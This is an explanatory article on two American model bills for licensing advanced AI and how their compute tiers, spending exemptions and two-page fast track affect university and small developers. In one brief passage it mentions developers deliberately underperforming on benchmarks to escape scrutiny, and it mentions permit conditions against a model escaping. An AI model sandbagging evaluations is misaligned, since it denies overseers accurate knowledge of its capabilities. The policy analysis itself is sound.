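# Exemptions for low-concern AI models and the protection of academic and small developers in safety advocates' licensing drafts

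## What are these licensing drafts, and why do they exempt anyone?

AI licensing drafts are proposed laws that would require developers to get a government permit before training, holding or releasing certain AI systems. Organisations worried about catastrophic AI accidents or misuse have written several. The drafts aim their permits at the most capable systems and ease the requirements for other developers through a bottom class of systems that needs no permit, a short application form for specialised systems, and fee waivers for some applicants. People disagree about whether these exemptions protect university groups, start-ups and volunteers as well as the drafters claim. The central texts are two model bills from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. A model bill is a complete draft law written for legislators to adopt in whole or in part, and it has no legal force.

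### The Center for AI Policy and its two bills

The Center for AI Policy had three officers when it introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum: Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The founders told policymakers openly that they feared human extinction. They also thought that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and would need secured computing resources and a readiness to shut projects down. "Our regulation aims to build that capacity," they wrote. This is why they favored permits, since a government that wants to be able to stop a training run needs a law that applies before the run starts.

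The first bill was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, or RAAIA. The Center put it online on 11 March 2024 under the heading *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and formally announced it on 9 April in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to run the permit system. It would also provide for monitoring of AI hardware, set civil and criminal liability, protect whistleblowers and give the agency emergency powers.

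That agency's name also appears in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report from the same weeks. The State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, a small safety company, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The report is dated 26 February 2024 and carries a disclaimer that its views are not the government's. In the fourth of its five "lines of effort", *Defense in Depth* proposes that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with licensing powers, along with a liability regime. It only outlines the agency, whereas RAAIA supplies statutory text for one. The Center for AI Policy presented RAAIA as corresponding to that fourth line, but added that it did not necessarily agree with everything in the 284-page plan.

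A redraft, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act (RAIA), followed on 29 April 2025. In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2025) described a narrower scope that exempted anyone who spends less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI, meaning systems with limited applications. Private auditors would examine a frontier system, then a new federal office would review the audit and decide whether to grant a deployment permit. Green-Lowe, by then executive director, called this "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems". On the bill's landing page, *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center again invited Congress to use all or any part of the text.

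The Center no longer exists. Green-Lowe published an appeal warning that it would have to close within 30 days without new money, and a former staff member later confirmed the closure in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" is AI safety). The former staff member blames hasty hiring, internal disagreement and funders who prefer research to advocacy, and counts more than 400 meetings with congressional staff over two years. The former staff member knew of no other advocacy organisation still developing a legislative framework this ambitious, which leaves the two bills without a sponsor to revise them.

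### Permits and their alternatives

A permit system requires developers to get approval before they proceed. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through RAAIA clause by clause and found four permits for the systems of highest concern: one to assemble the hardware, one to train, one to possess the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and one to deploy it. Each permit covers a particular system or set of machines, and a substantial change requires a new application.

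Disclosure laws let a company release a model without anyone's permission once it has met their requirements. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), these laws usually require a frontier developer to publish a document on how it assesses and handles catastrophic risk, publish a description of each model's capabilities and test results, and report serious incidents to the government. Some also require an outside auditor. Liability applies even later, because the company acts as it thinks best and people sue if they are harmed.

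The case for permits is that liability and disclosure are not enough when the harm is enormous. No court can make a company pay more than it owns, and publishing a safety document does not stop a reckless release. Harris and colleagues stress that the worst outcomes are irreversible. Green-Lowe objected that existing law let private companies deploy any model, however dangerous. Both Center bills therefore combine permits with liability and monitoring rather than treating them as substitutes. Legislators have mostly chosen lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the strictest state proposals failed while disclosure rules close to existing industry practice became law.

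As of early December 2026, US law requires no permit to train or release an AI model. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the mandatory bills as not yet enacted. Bullock nevertheless applied the phrase "de facto licensing" to an export-control order of 12 June 2026 that made the developer Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model. Access was restored on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applied the same phrase to a nominally voluntary White House framework for testing frontier models, which the administration had still not published in mid-October. A pending bill to ban superintelligence does include a permit requirement, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government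 Permission to Train AI Models*.

### Why sort models into tiers?

Most AI systems, such as spam filters, could not cause a catastrophe even if their makers tried, and an agency that had to read an application for each of them would have no time for the few that might. RAAIA therefore sorts systems into four concern tiers by their presumed danger. On thezvi's reading, low-concern systems face no restrictions, medium-concern systems need registration and monthly testing, high-concern systems need permits, and extremely high-concern systems face further precautions.

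The word "presumed" matters because the amount of computation used in training is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Two models trained with the same amount may differ a good deal in capability. But capabilities are fully apparent only after training, which is too late for a rule about training, while a developer can calculate the computation in advance and an inspector can check it against hardware records. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that compute thresholds make an excellent first filter but work best together with tiered requirements, carve-outs and exemptions.

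In Gladstone's plan, Harris and colleagues give another reason to monitor computation. They measure safety margins by "breakout" time, the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current best. Their example regime aims for a breakout time of 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023. By this measure, a large stock of chips concerns a regulator even before anyone has built anything dangerous with it.

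### The objection

Critics' first objection is that applying for a licence costs small developers a larger share of their budgets. Even if the application is free, someone has to spend months reading the rules, writing the safety plan, running the tests and answering the agency's questions, and much of that work is the same whoever applies. If it cost $200,000, an invented figure, that would be 0.02 per cent of what a company spends on a $1 billion training run, but 40 per cent of a university group's $500,000 grant. Delay is also harder on small developers, because a large firm can sell other products while it waits, whereas a doctoral student has a deadline.

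Open science raises a different difficulty, because it is hard to see how RAAIA's deployment permit could cover openly released models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that users can adapt such models to their own needs and run them on their own machines, and that competition among hosting firms pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further, typically with a small fraction of the original computation. Much academic work consists of fine-tuning an open-weight model and publishing the result so that others can test it. As thezvi reads RAAIA, a deployment permit covers one final version of a model and one set of users, and a developer who substantially changes either must apply again.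 Someone who posts weights on the internet cannot list the users or stop them from changing the model.

The training permit is poorly suited to research for a similar reason. An applicant must state the system's features in advance and apply again to add one, but researchers often do not yet know what they will want to add.

RAAIA's agency could also refuse applications. It would score applicants partly on their resources, abilities and reputation, which established companies have and newcomers mostly lack. A company could spend heavily on a model, score well on every item it knew about and still not get permission to sell it, and investors would value new firms lower because of that risk. Thezvi, who liked much of the bill, thought the scoring could end in "generally locking out newcomers" and wrote of the whole arrangement, "I do not trust the process." Will Duffield of the Cato Institute,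 a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", the American legal term for government censorship before publication.

Recent events support this worry by showing that discretion over releases and unequal access to the rules are more than theoretical concerns. After the Fable 5 order, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argued that a president with unchecked power to pull models from the market invites cronyism and could punish companies for protected speech. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read the White House's unpublished testing framework were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely not seen it. Neither case involves a statutory permit with published criteria and a right of appeal, so neither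 settles how RAAIA's agency would have behaved.

People who want regulation accept part of this argument. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that excessive regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness, and list this among the difficulties their own plan faces. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill on extreme AI risks, states that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

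### The drafters' answer

The Center replied that the people in these examples would never have to deal with the permit office, because only the most capable systems need permission and few organisations can afford to build them. According to the 2025 announcement, the bill applies to the largest general-purpose systems and exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. "We're not trying to stop AI progress," Green-Lowe said.

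The exemption answers the cost argument well, provided the threshold is where the drafters say it is and stays there, since a university group that needs no permit pays nothing for one. It answers the incumbency argument less well. The newcomer who most threatens an established company is trying to build something as good, and so has to cross the threshold and face the same scoring as everyone else. The exemption partly answers the concern about open science, because a researcher with a small budget may be exempt but still depend on a larger open-weight model that somebody else needed permission to release.

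### Measuring training computation

RAAIA initially sets its lowest threshold at 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold applies to the total for the training run, not to FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. CSIS mistakenly spells out FLOP as floating-point operations per second when it describes the thresholds in American bills.

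There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, essentially its weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under RAAIA's line. Fine-tuning that model on another billion tokens would add 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about one fifteen-thousandth as much.

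The other estimate starts from the machines:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve, since they spend part of every second waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The total is 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6), or about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just over the threshold. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer would not need to do anything. An outsider who does not know the utilisation has to guess it, and near a threshold that guess can determine whether the developer appears to have crossed it.

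## Which models does the Center for AI Policy's bill leave alone?

RAAIA, the 2024 bill, would require no filings from the developer of a low-concern system. The bill also calls this bottom class Tier 1 and defines it as systems without capabilities "likely to pose major security risks". Initially, a system would be deemed low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, so developers could usually tell whether a system qualifies by calculating its training computation. Thezvi thought the threshold should have been higher. He wrote that developers below it "presumably do not have to do anything", because he found duties for the higher tiers and none for this one.

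### The wording of the low-concern test

Legislators use "deemed" when they want officials to treat a thing as belonging to a class whether or not it does. A developer who trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP therefore does not have to show that it is harmless. On a literal reading, the agency could not demand a permit application even if it suspected that the model was dangerous. The wording of Tier 2 supports this reading, because it covers systems above the compute threshold only if they do not meet the criteria for a higher tier, and the Tier 1 test has no such condition. A court might still prefer the general definition, under which a model with a dangerous capability is plainly not low-concern. But the literal reading helps small developers, who can then calculate whether a model qualifies before they rent any chips.

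"Initially" most naturally means that 10^24 is the law's starting number, which the agency may later replace. It could also mean that each system starts out as low-concern and may lose that status once people know more about it, which would make the exemption much weaker. The first meaning fits better with the rest of the bill, which requires a yearly review of the high-concern thresholds. It also matches *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which advises regulators to update such numbers and add other measures as the technology changes. A laboratory planning three years ahead can therefore rely on the current exemption only for its current models.

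Because the limit applies only to the "final training run," developers don't have to count the compute they use in earlier experiments. Research groups usually train many small models to choose a design before they train the one they publish. Suppose a group runs 20 experiments at 10^23 FLOP each, then trains its published model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. It has used 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, nearly three times the limit, but it has no obligations to the agency because its final run is under the limit.

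That helps researchers, but it also helps anyone who wants to make a large project look small. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises rules that count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated computation and discarded branches (versions of a model that the developer abandons). It argues that such rules could let developers keep substantial parts of their work out of oversight.

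The phrase "final training run" is hardest to apply to fine-tuning. If it covers only a short fine-tuning session, the resulting model is in Tier 1, however large the original was. If the original developer's computation counts too, a graduate student who adapts a big open-weight model ends up with a model in the same tier as the original. The definition allows either reading. Thezvi assumes that fine-tuning a high-concern model would need a separate permit, which implies that the fine-tuned model stays in the original's tier. For a university group that mostly adapts other people's models, this matters more than whether the threshold is 10^24 or 10^25.

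### Medium concern: registration and a monthly test

Tier 2 systems have a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk. The bill's examples are systems that might speed up work on bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents if they turned out somewhat more powerful or harder to control than expected. Initially, a system falls into this tier if its final run used at least 10^24 FLOP and it does not meet the criteria for a higher tier.

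The developer needs no permit but must register a training plan in advance. According to thezvi, the plan must state who is doing the training, the most computation they will use, the system's purpose, where the training will take place (including any cloud service), and the system's final scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that the agency selects. He found it odd to ask for final scores before training starts, and to ask for the "purpose" of a general system. Perhaps the drafters wanted forecasts, which a developer could supply, though a small group would find forecasting harder than reporting measured scores.

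After registering, the developer tests the system every month. If it reaches 80 per cent on any benchmark in the definition of a high-concern system, the developer has to report the result and stop training, because the system now belongs in Tier 3. Deliberately doing badly on a benchmark to escape scrutiny would be a misdemeanour, and thezvi considered that far too light a penalty for what he regarded as lying on an application.

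He cites the clause that lists the benchmarks but does not name them, so readers cannot judge how demanding the 80 per cent limit is. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25 per cent, and a fairly modest model might reach 80. Reaching 80 per cent on a set of unsolved research problems would be much harder. Since registration itself takes little work, the choice of benchmarks largely determines how many Tier 2 developers would end up in the permit system.

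Monthly testing also treats small and large developers differently. A developer with the 1,000 chips of the earlier example, running at 40 per cent utilisation, needs about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a run that just crosses that threshold would finish around the time the first monthly test fell due. A company with 10,000 of the same chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP between tests. A limit on the computation allowed between tests would have put both developers under equally close supervision.

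Even so, Tier 2 addresses much of the complaint about official discretion, because the developer tells the agency its plans and then proceeds without waiting for approval. The developer still has to pay for paperwork and testing, and it can lose the right to continue halfway through a training run.

### High concern: four permits

A system belongs in Tier 3 if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier of AI development. A model could meet the frontier criterion this year and fall well behind the best models two years later. A model with a dangerous capability would still qualify, since a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better one appears. The 80 per cent limit does not move with the frontier either, so more ordinary models would reach it as they improve, unless the agency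 changed the tests.

The agency would judge applications for the four permits (hardware, training, model weights and deployment) by different considerations, which thezvi goes through one by one:

- For a hardware permit, the agency would look at how the applicant checks customers' identities and controls what they do, and at its protection against hacking and physical theft.
- For a training permit, the applicant specifies the most the system is meant to be able to do and explains why that is safe. It also offers a theory of how capabilities will develop during training, and a plan for what to do if the theory fails, up to halting the run. The agency would want a computing budget, a schedule, and safeguards against the model escaping and against unauthorised access.
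- For possession of the weights, the agency would consider security against theft, who has access, and how dangerous the weights are.
- Before deployment, the applicant presents evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", roughly that it reliably behaves as intended, under plausible conditions. It also needs plans for tracing and monitoring the system, shutting it down, and preventing later changes from making it more dangerous. The agency would weigh catastrophic uses, and the risk that the system could spread by itself or speed up AI research.

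Human officials called "AI Judges" would decide the applications. The agency would choose three at random for each panel, which would have 60 days to decide, with help from private technical evaluators. The panel could attach conditions or ask for revisions, and the agency could require safeguards such as outside audits, limits on computation and insurance. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Thezvi noticed that the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet that deadline.

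The penalties would do little to encourage a nervous developer to apply for a permit. Using or improving a frontier model without one is a misdemeanour that carries a sentence of six months to a year. Going ahead after the agency has rejected an application is a felony that carries 10 to 25 years. Thezvi disliked these incentives, under which a developer who expects a refusal faces a much lighter sentence if it never applies.

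RAAIA also has a clause protecting existing systems. Thezvi mentions the clause but doesn't give its terms, so it is unclear how much it would help someone who already has a high-concern model. Permits apply to particular versions, so a substantially changed model would probably count as new. A university could then keep using a model it had downloaded before the law took effect, but would need permission to release its own improved version.

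The highest tier, Tier 4, covers systems of extremely high concern, which the bill leaves largely undefined. The agency would have 12 months after passage to write the definition and 30 months to write the deployment requirements. It would have to consider whether the architecture is fundamentally safe, whether anyone has proved mathematically that the system is robustly aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate by itself or dangerously accelerate science. Thezvi doubted that any system worth putting in the tier could pass, and read the provision as a ban in practice until safety methods improve. A small developer is unlikely to build a Tier 4 system by accident, although the bill sets no numerical threshold for the tier.

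### One laboratory's progress through the tiers

An imaginary laboratory has ten staff and rents 1,000 chips of the kind described above. It first trains a model of 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the Tier 1 limit. The laboratory therefore files nothing, and it can train the model, publish the weights and start on the next one without the agency knowing that the laboratory exists.

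Its next model has 8 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is still small by parameter count, but the amount of data puts it in Tier 2. Before training starts, the laboratory registers the people responsible, a maximum computing budget, the model's purpose, its cloud provider and the benchmark scores. The run takes about five weeks, so it includes one monthly test. The model scores 62 per cent on its best benchmark, and the laboratory completes the run. The laboratory has had more administration to do than last time, but it has not needed permission.

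The laboratory then plans a more ambitious model, with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and six months on its chips. The laboratory registers again as a Tier 2 developer, since it does not expect the model to reach 80 per cent on any benchmark. The model's best scores in the first three months are 71, 74 and 78 per cent. In the fourth month it scores 81 per cent on one benchmark, and the laboratory has to stop with about a third of the training left.

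To finish the run, the laboratory now needs a training permit. It has to explain how it expects capabilities to develop, although its own forecast has just proved wrong. It also needs a permit to possess the weights, but the half-trained weights are already on its disks, and thezvi mentions no grace period. Either the laboratory or its cloud provider needs a hardware permit for the chips. The considerations for that permit, such as checking customers' identities and preventing physical theft, suit the provider better, but a provider that has never served a high-concern developer may not have one. After training, the laboratory applies for a deployment permit.

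The laboratory could submit the other applications together, but the deployment permit covers the final version, which does not exist until training ends. Even if every panel meets its deadline and approves at once, the laboratory may wait 60 days in the middle of its run and another 60 at the end. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost about $8.75 million. Keeping 1,000 chips idle through the first wait would add $2.9 million, or about a third of that cost. The laboratory could instead give up the chips and hope to rent them again later.

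The laboratory could have protected itself by applying for the Tier 3 permits before it started, but then it would have gained nothing from the middle tier.

### What the 2025 redraft leaves out

RAIA, the 2025 version of the bill, exempts far more people. The Center for AI Policy's announcement describes two exemptions, one for training budgets under $1 billion and one for narrow AI, and a developer needs to qualify for only one of them. A company could spend $3 billion on a weather model and still be exempt, provided the model had limited applications.

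The redraft looks like an improvement for specialised systems. After Neil Chilson criticised the first bill in *Reason*, Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather forecasting models. But according to thezvi, the first bill listed weather forecasting among the uses that qualified for the short form, so at least some makers of these systems would still have had to file something. The redraft is closer to Green-Lowe's description of the bill.

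The $1 billion exemption is harder to interpret, because the announcement doesn't explain how to add up the money. The announcement refers to developers and what they spend, and the redraft defines the term "high-compute AI developer"; both suggest a total for each developer. But the announcement doesn't specify a period, so the limit might apply to a single model, a year's work or everything the developer has ever trained. A company that trains two models a year at $300 million each would stay exempt if the limit applied to each model or each year's spending. If it applied to all spending to date, the company would lose its exemption in the second year, with its fourth model.

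Somebody also has to decide whether salaries, data and failed experiments count as training costs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, because otherwise they could avoid a rule by dividing a model between them. If three partners each spent $400 million, counting by company would exempt all of them, even though together they spent $1.2 billion.

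New York's legislators were more precise, setting separate amounts for the model and the developer and specifying that both referred to computing costs. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that the version they first passed applied to developers who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. A model could count as frontier by using more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

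RAIA's definition of a frontier model also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in some cases. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer had to exceed both limits before the law applied, the $1 billion limit would usually determine whether it was covered. If exceeding either were enough, the law would cover the developer of a $140 million model despite the promised exemption. The Center for AI Policy's announcement supports the first interpretation, since it exempts developers below $1 billion without qualification, but it does not mention 10^26.

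At the same prices, RAAIA's 10^24 line corresponds to about $1.4 million of computation. Comparing that with RAIA's $1 billion limit overstates the change, because a developer just above the old line had to register and test but did not need a permit. The difference is still very large for the imaginary laboratory, whose third model costs less than 1 per cent of the new limit. Under RAIA, the laboratory could keep training that model even if it scored 81 or 95 per cent on a benchmark. As far as the announcement shows, it would have nothing to register either.

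The announcement contains neither concern tiers nor a short form, and both may have become unnecessary. Because the bill exempts narrow systems and developers who spend less, it covers only one class of large general-purpose systems, and makers of specialised systems no longer need an easier application. The announcement describes only deployment permits, and the new federal office could demand further safeguards before issuing one. Green-Lowe also describes a power to block deployment when an audit does not satisfy the office. If the training permit has gone, even the largest developers could finish a training run before asking for permission, and the government would have to rely on hardware monitoring and emergency powers to stop it earlier.

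Green-Lowe says the Center redrafted the bill because it wanted a "more Republican-friendly scheme" with a larger role for private auditors and less bureaucracy and administrative law. This explains the auditors but not why the limit is $1 billion rather than $100 million, and neither the announcement nor the bill's landing page gives a reason for the figure. Green-Lowe's account of the dangers does explain why the Center could accept a high limit. He is most worried about bioweapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI progress that feeds on itself) and people gradually losing power to AI, and he writes that most models do not significantly increase these risks. On the landing page, the Center calls the redraft "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity, so it evidently believed that the minimum could leave out everyone below $1 billion.

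A university or start-up can immediately understand a spending limit, but it works less well for enforcement because a company's accounts are more open to dispute than its chip records. In its comments to California, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It wanted a clear threshold that officials could measure and verify, and thought compute came closest for now.

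As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit in FLOP covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets, while a fixed limit in dollars exempts larger and larger models. If the price of computation halved, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 7 × 10^26. Small developers would be better off under the 2025 limit than the 2024 one from the day it became law, and the difference would grow as computing got cheaper if neither number changed.

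The table compares the two versions, using thezvi's reading for 2024 and the Center for AI Policy's announcement for 2025.

| | RAAIA (2024) | RAIA (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main exemption | Systems under 10^24 FLOP | Developers who spend less than $1 billion on training |
| What counts towards the limit | Computation in the final training run | Training spending; no period or list of costs in the announcement |
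| Classes of system | Four concern tiers | One class of large general-purpose systems; no tiers in the announcement |
| Duties without a permit | Tier 2: registered plan, monthly tests, report and stop at 80 per cent | None in the announcement for exempt developers |
| Permits | Hardware, training, model weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who examines an application | Three-member panel with private technical evaluators | Private auditors, then the Frontier AI Administration |
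| Specialised or narrow systems | Short form of under two pages for listed uses | Exempt if their applications are limited |
| Systems that already exist | Protective clause | No provision in the announcement |
| The imaginary laboratory's third model | Tier 2, then Tier 3 when it scores 81 per cent | Exempt while the laboratory's spending stays under $1 billion |

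## Who can use the two-page fast track?

RAAIA's fast track is a short application for makers of specialised systems that would otherwise have to go through the full permit process. Section 8(d)(1) limits the form to less than two pages and, as thezvi reports, gives nine examples of systems that should qualify: self-driving cars, navigation, weather forecasting, economic forecasting, search engines, recommendation engines, image generators, fraud detection and software for finding mineral deposits.

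The listed systems are only examples, so the agency could accept others. A maker of navigation software could point to the list, but a company whose software reads X-rays or translates contracts would have to persuade the agency that its product is as specialised as a search engine.

### From the form to the permit

A developer has to work out its tier before considering the short form. Section 8 sets out the four permits for high-concern systems before it offers the form. Developers in Tiers 1 and 2 need no permit, so they have no application to file. Nothing in thezvi's account suggests that the maker of a specialised Tier 2 system could skip registration or the monthly tests.

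If the agency's benchmarks consist of written questions, a specialised system such as a weather model, which takes in and puts out only temperatures and pressures, will never score 80 per cent because it cannot answer any of them. It could still enter Tier 3 under the general definition, as a system at or near the frontier of AI development. The world's best weather model is arguably at that frontier, even though it isn't considered dangerous, and this may be why the drafters wanted a fast track.

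Thezvi doesn't list the form's questions, but two pages are too short for most of a normal application, including the detailed forecasts and security plans. The form could fit the applicant's name, a description of the system, its purpose and perhaps the amount of computation used to train it. The agency would therefore have to rely largely on what the applicant says the system is for.

Developers who use the short form may still face a long wait, because Thezvi mentions no separate panel for short forms and no deadline earlier than the usual 60 days. Suppose the ordinary procedure applies, and a bank retrains its fraud-detection model every month because thieves keep changing their methods. If the model is in Tier 3 and each retraining counts as a substantial change, the bank would write fewer than 24 pages a year, but each version might be two months out of date before the bank could use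 it. A one-week deadline would help the bank far more than a shorter form.

As far as thezvi's account shows, a successful applicant gets the same permit as anyone else. The developer may then do what it described in the application. If it adds a feature that requires a new permit, it can use the fast track again where appropriate. Thezvi asked Google's Gemini chatbot what counts as a feature. Its speculative answer was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count, but making the model faster or more efficient would not. Thezvi considered speed and efficiency much more relevant to safety than a button.

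### Purpose or capability?

All nine examples describe what a model is used for, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, and two models with the same use can have enormously different capabilities. For example, two companies could both truthfully put "search engine" on the form even if one's software matches words and counts links while the other's is a large language model that reads web pages and writes an answer. The language model might also be able to write malicious software.

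Thezvi thought the list started well but got less convincing towards the end, and his example was the last item, image generators. The bill apparently describes them as working from "typically no more than thirty words of text", and he replied that an image generator could do "scary stuff" with that much. Thirty words are enough to ask for a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe. That isn't the kind of catastrophe RAAIA is mainly about, so a system that only makes pictures might still deserve the short form. But an image generator may be part of a more general model. In 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and a developer who described such a model only as an image generator would leave out nearly everything it can do.

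Thezvi would rather decide who gets the fast track mostly by underlying capabilities. He also wants easy waivers for people who can say that "what I am doing cannot create any new dangers". Capabilities are a better test in principle, but before training an applicant can only forecast them, and the full training application is long mostly because it asks for forecasts. Purpose is a worse guide to danger, but the applicant knows it from the start and can state it in a sentence.

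A compromise would be to judge a system by its inputs and outputs. A model that uses maps of air pressure to predict later ones can't give anyone instructions for making a weapon, and an official could establish this from a description of the model without knowing how accurate it will be. Tools for locating minerals and detecting fraud would usually pass too. Search engines that write their own answers and image generators that also produce text would not. Their developers would have to file the full application or show in some other way that the underlying model was harmless.

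Economic forecasting would also pass, and the compromise might fail there. Jules Robins, the only other person who took up thezvi's public request to read the bill, worried about powerful models built for a narrow task that acquire broad capabilities along the way. His example was a model that predicts supply and demand, which might do best by forecasting the future of the whole Earth system. Such a model would output only a few numbers but would have learned a great deal to produce them. Thezvi had also considered this loophole and doubted, on his reading of the bill, that a narrow purpose would reduce the requirements very much, but he agreed that the loophole needed watching.

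Thezvi also guessed that the drafters might mostly have had small fine-tuning jobs in mind. Suppose a shop adapts a high-concern general-purpose model, "GPT-N" in his example, to recommend products to its customers. The shop adds very little computation, and the original developer has already had to satisfy the agency, so a second full application would largely repeat the first. A short form makes sense here. It may even be unnecessary, because the fine-tuned model would fall into Tier 1 if "final training run" refers only to the shop's own fine-tuning.

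But the agency can't tell from the shop's purpose whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's safeguards. Thezvi points out, in discussing open-weight models, that people can fine-tune a model's alignment away. A careless developer could also do this by accident. The agency could ask for results from the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, which would fit on two pages and be more informative than the word "recommendation".

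His last worry was abuse, since the agency can't easily tell whether people will use a system only as the applicant claims. The bill's penalties provide some protection. An applicant who knowingly makes a false statement commits a felony and faces 10 to 25 years in prison, while one who knowingly submits an incomplete or misleading application commits a misdemeanour. Thezvi wasn't sure how to distinguish false from misleading, which would be especially hard on a form too short to be complete. The penalties also don't apply to a developer who honestly builds a search engine, adds no features, and later finds that it is good at hacking.

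The Center for AI Policy describes the 2025 redraft as exempting "narrow AI with limited applications", so someone still has to decide whether a search engine's applications are limited. If the developer decides and nobody checks, the government learns less about the system than it would have from the two-page form.

### Does RAAIA regulate weather forecasting?

In 2024, Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that it would create an agency to govern many kinds of AI, "from weather forecasting to weapons", and require companies to get permits before developing software. Green-Lowe, in his letter to the editor, called the article "deeply misleading" and said that RAAIA "explicitly exempts" weather models, but neither he nor Chilson cited a clause.

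Chilson probably got his example from the fast-track list. If a weather model needs a permit, even one easy to apply for, it is fair to say that the agency governs it. His sentence about software is far too broad, because developers in the bottom two tiers don't need permits and most software isn't AI.

Green-Lowe may have been thinking of the same list and regarded a two-page form as an exemption. Thezvi also describes the clause as making specialised systems "exempt", but the details he reports point to a lighter application. Exempt developers wouldn't have to submit a form, and the bill wouldn't need to waive their application fees, as it does for fast-track applicants.

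Green-Lowe could have made a better argument from the bill's general scope. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists a definition of "general-purpose AI" among the key provisions. Section 6(g), which thezvi quotes, states that Congress intends to give the agency authority over the major security risks of "advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". A weather model is not general-purpose, so the permit rules may not apply to it at all.

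This argument would also exempt most of the systems on the fast-track list. Self-driving cars and tools for finding minerals aren't general-purpose either, and the drafters had no reason to offer a short application to people who would never have to apply. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. The argument could still work if the list covers only general-purpose models that someone has adapted to a special use, which would fit thezvi's guess about fine-tuning. Then a weather model trained from scratch on weather records would be outside the permit system, while a language model adapted to write forecasts would qualify for the short form. This reading is possible, but relying on it would be risky for a developer because an unpermitted system could lead to a criminal charge.

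### The computation behind a weather model

Neither man mentioned the compute threshold in connection with weather, although it settles the matter for most weather models. Google DeepMind published GraphCast in 2023. The model learned from about four decades of weather data and can forecast the world's weather ten days ahead in under a minute. DeepMind trained it for roughly four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second. Even if the chips had run at full speed for all 28 days, which never happens in practice, the total would have been:

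32 × (2.75 × 10^14) × (2.42 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

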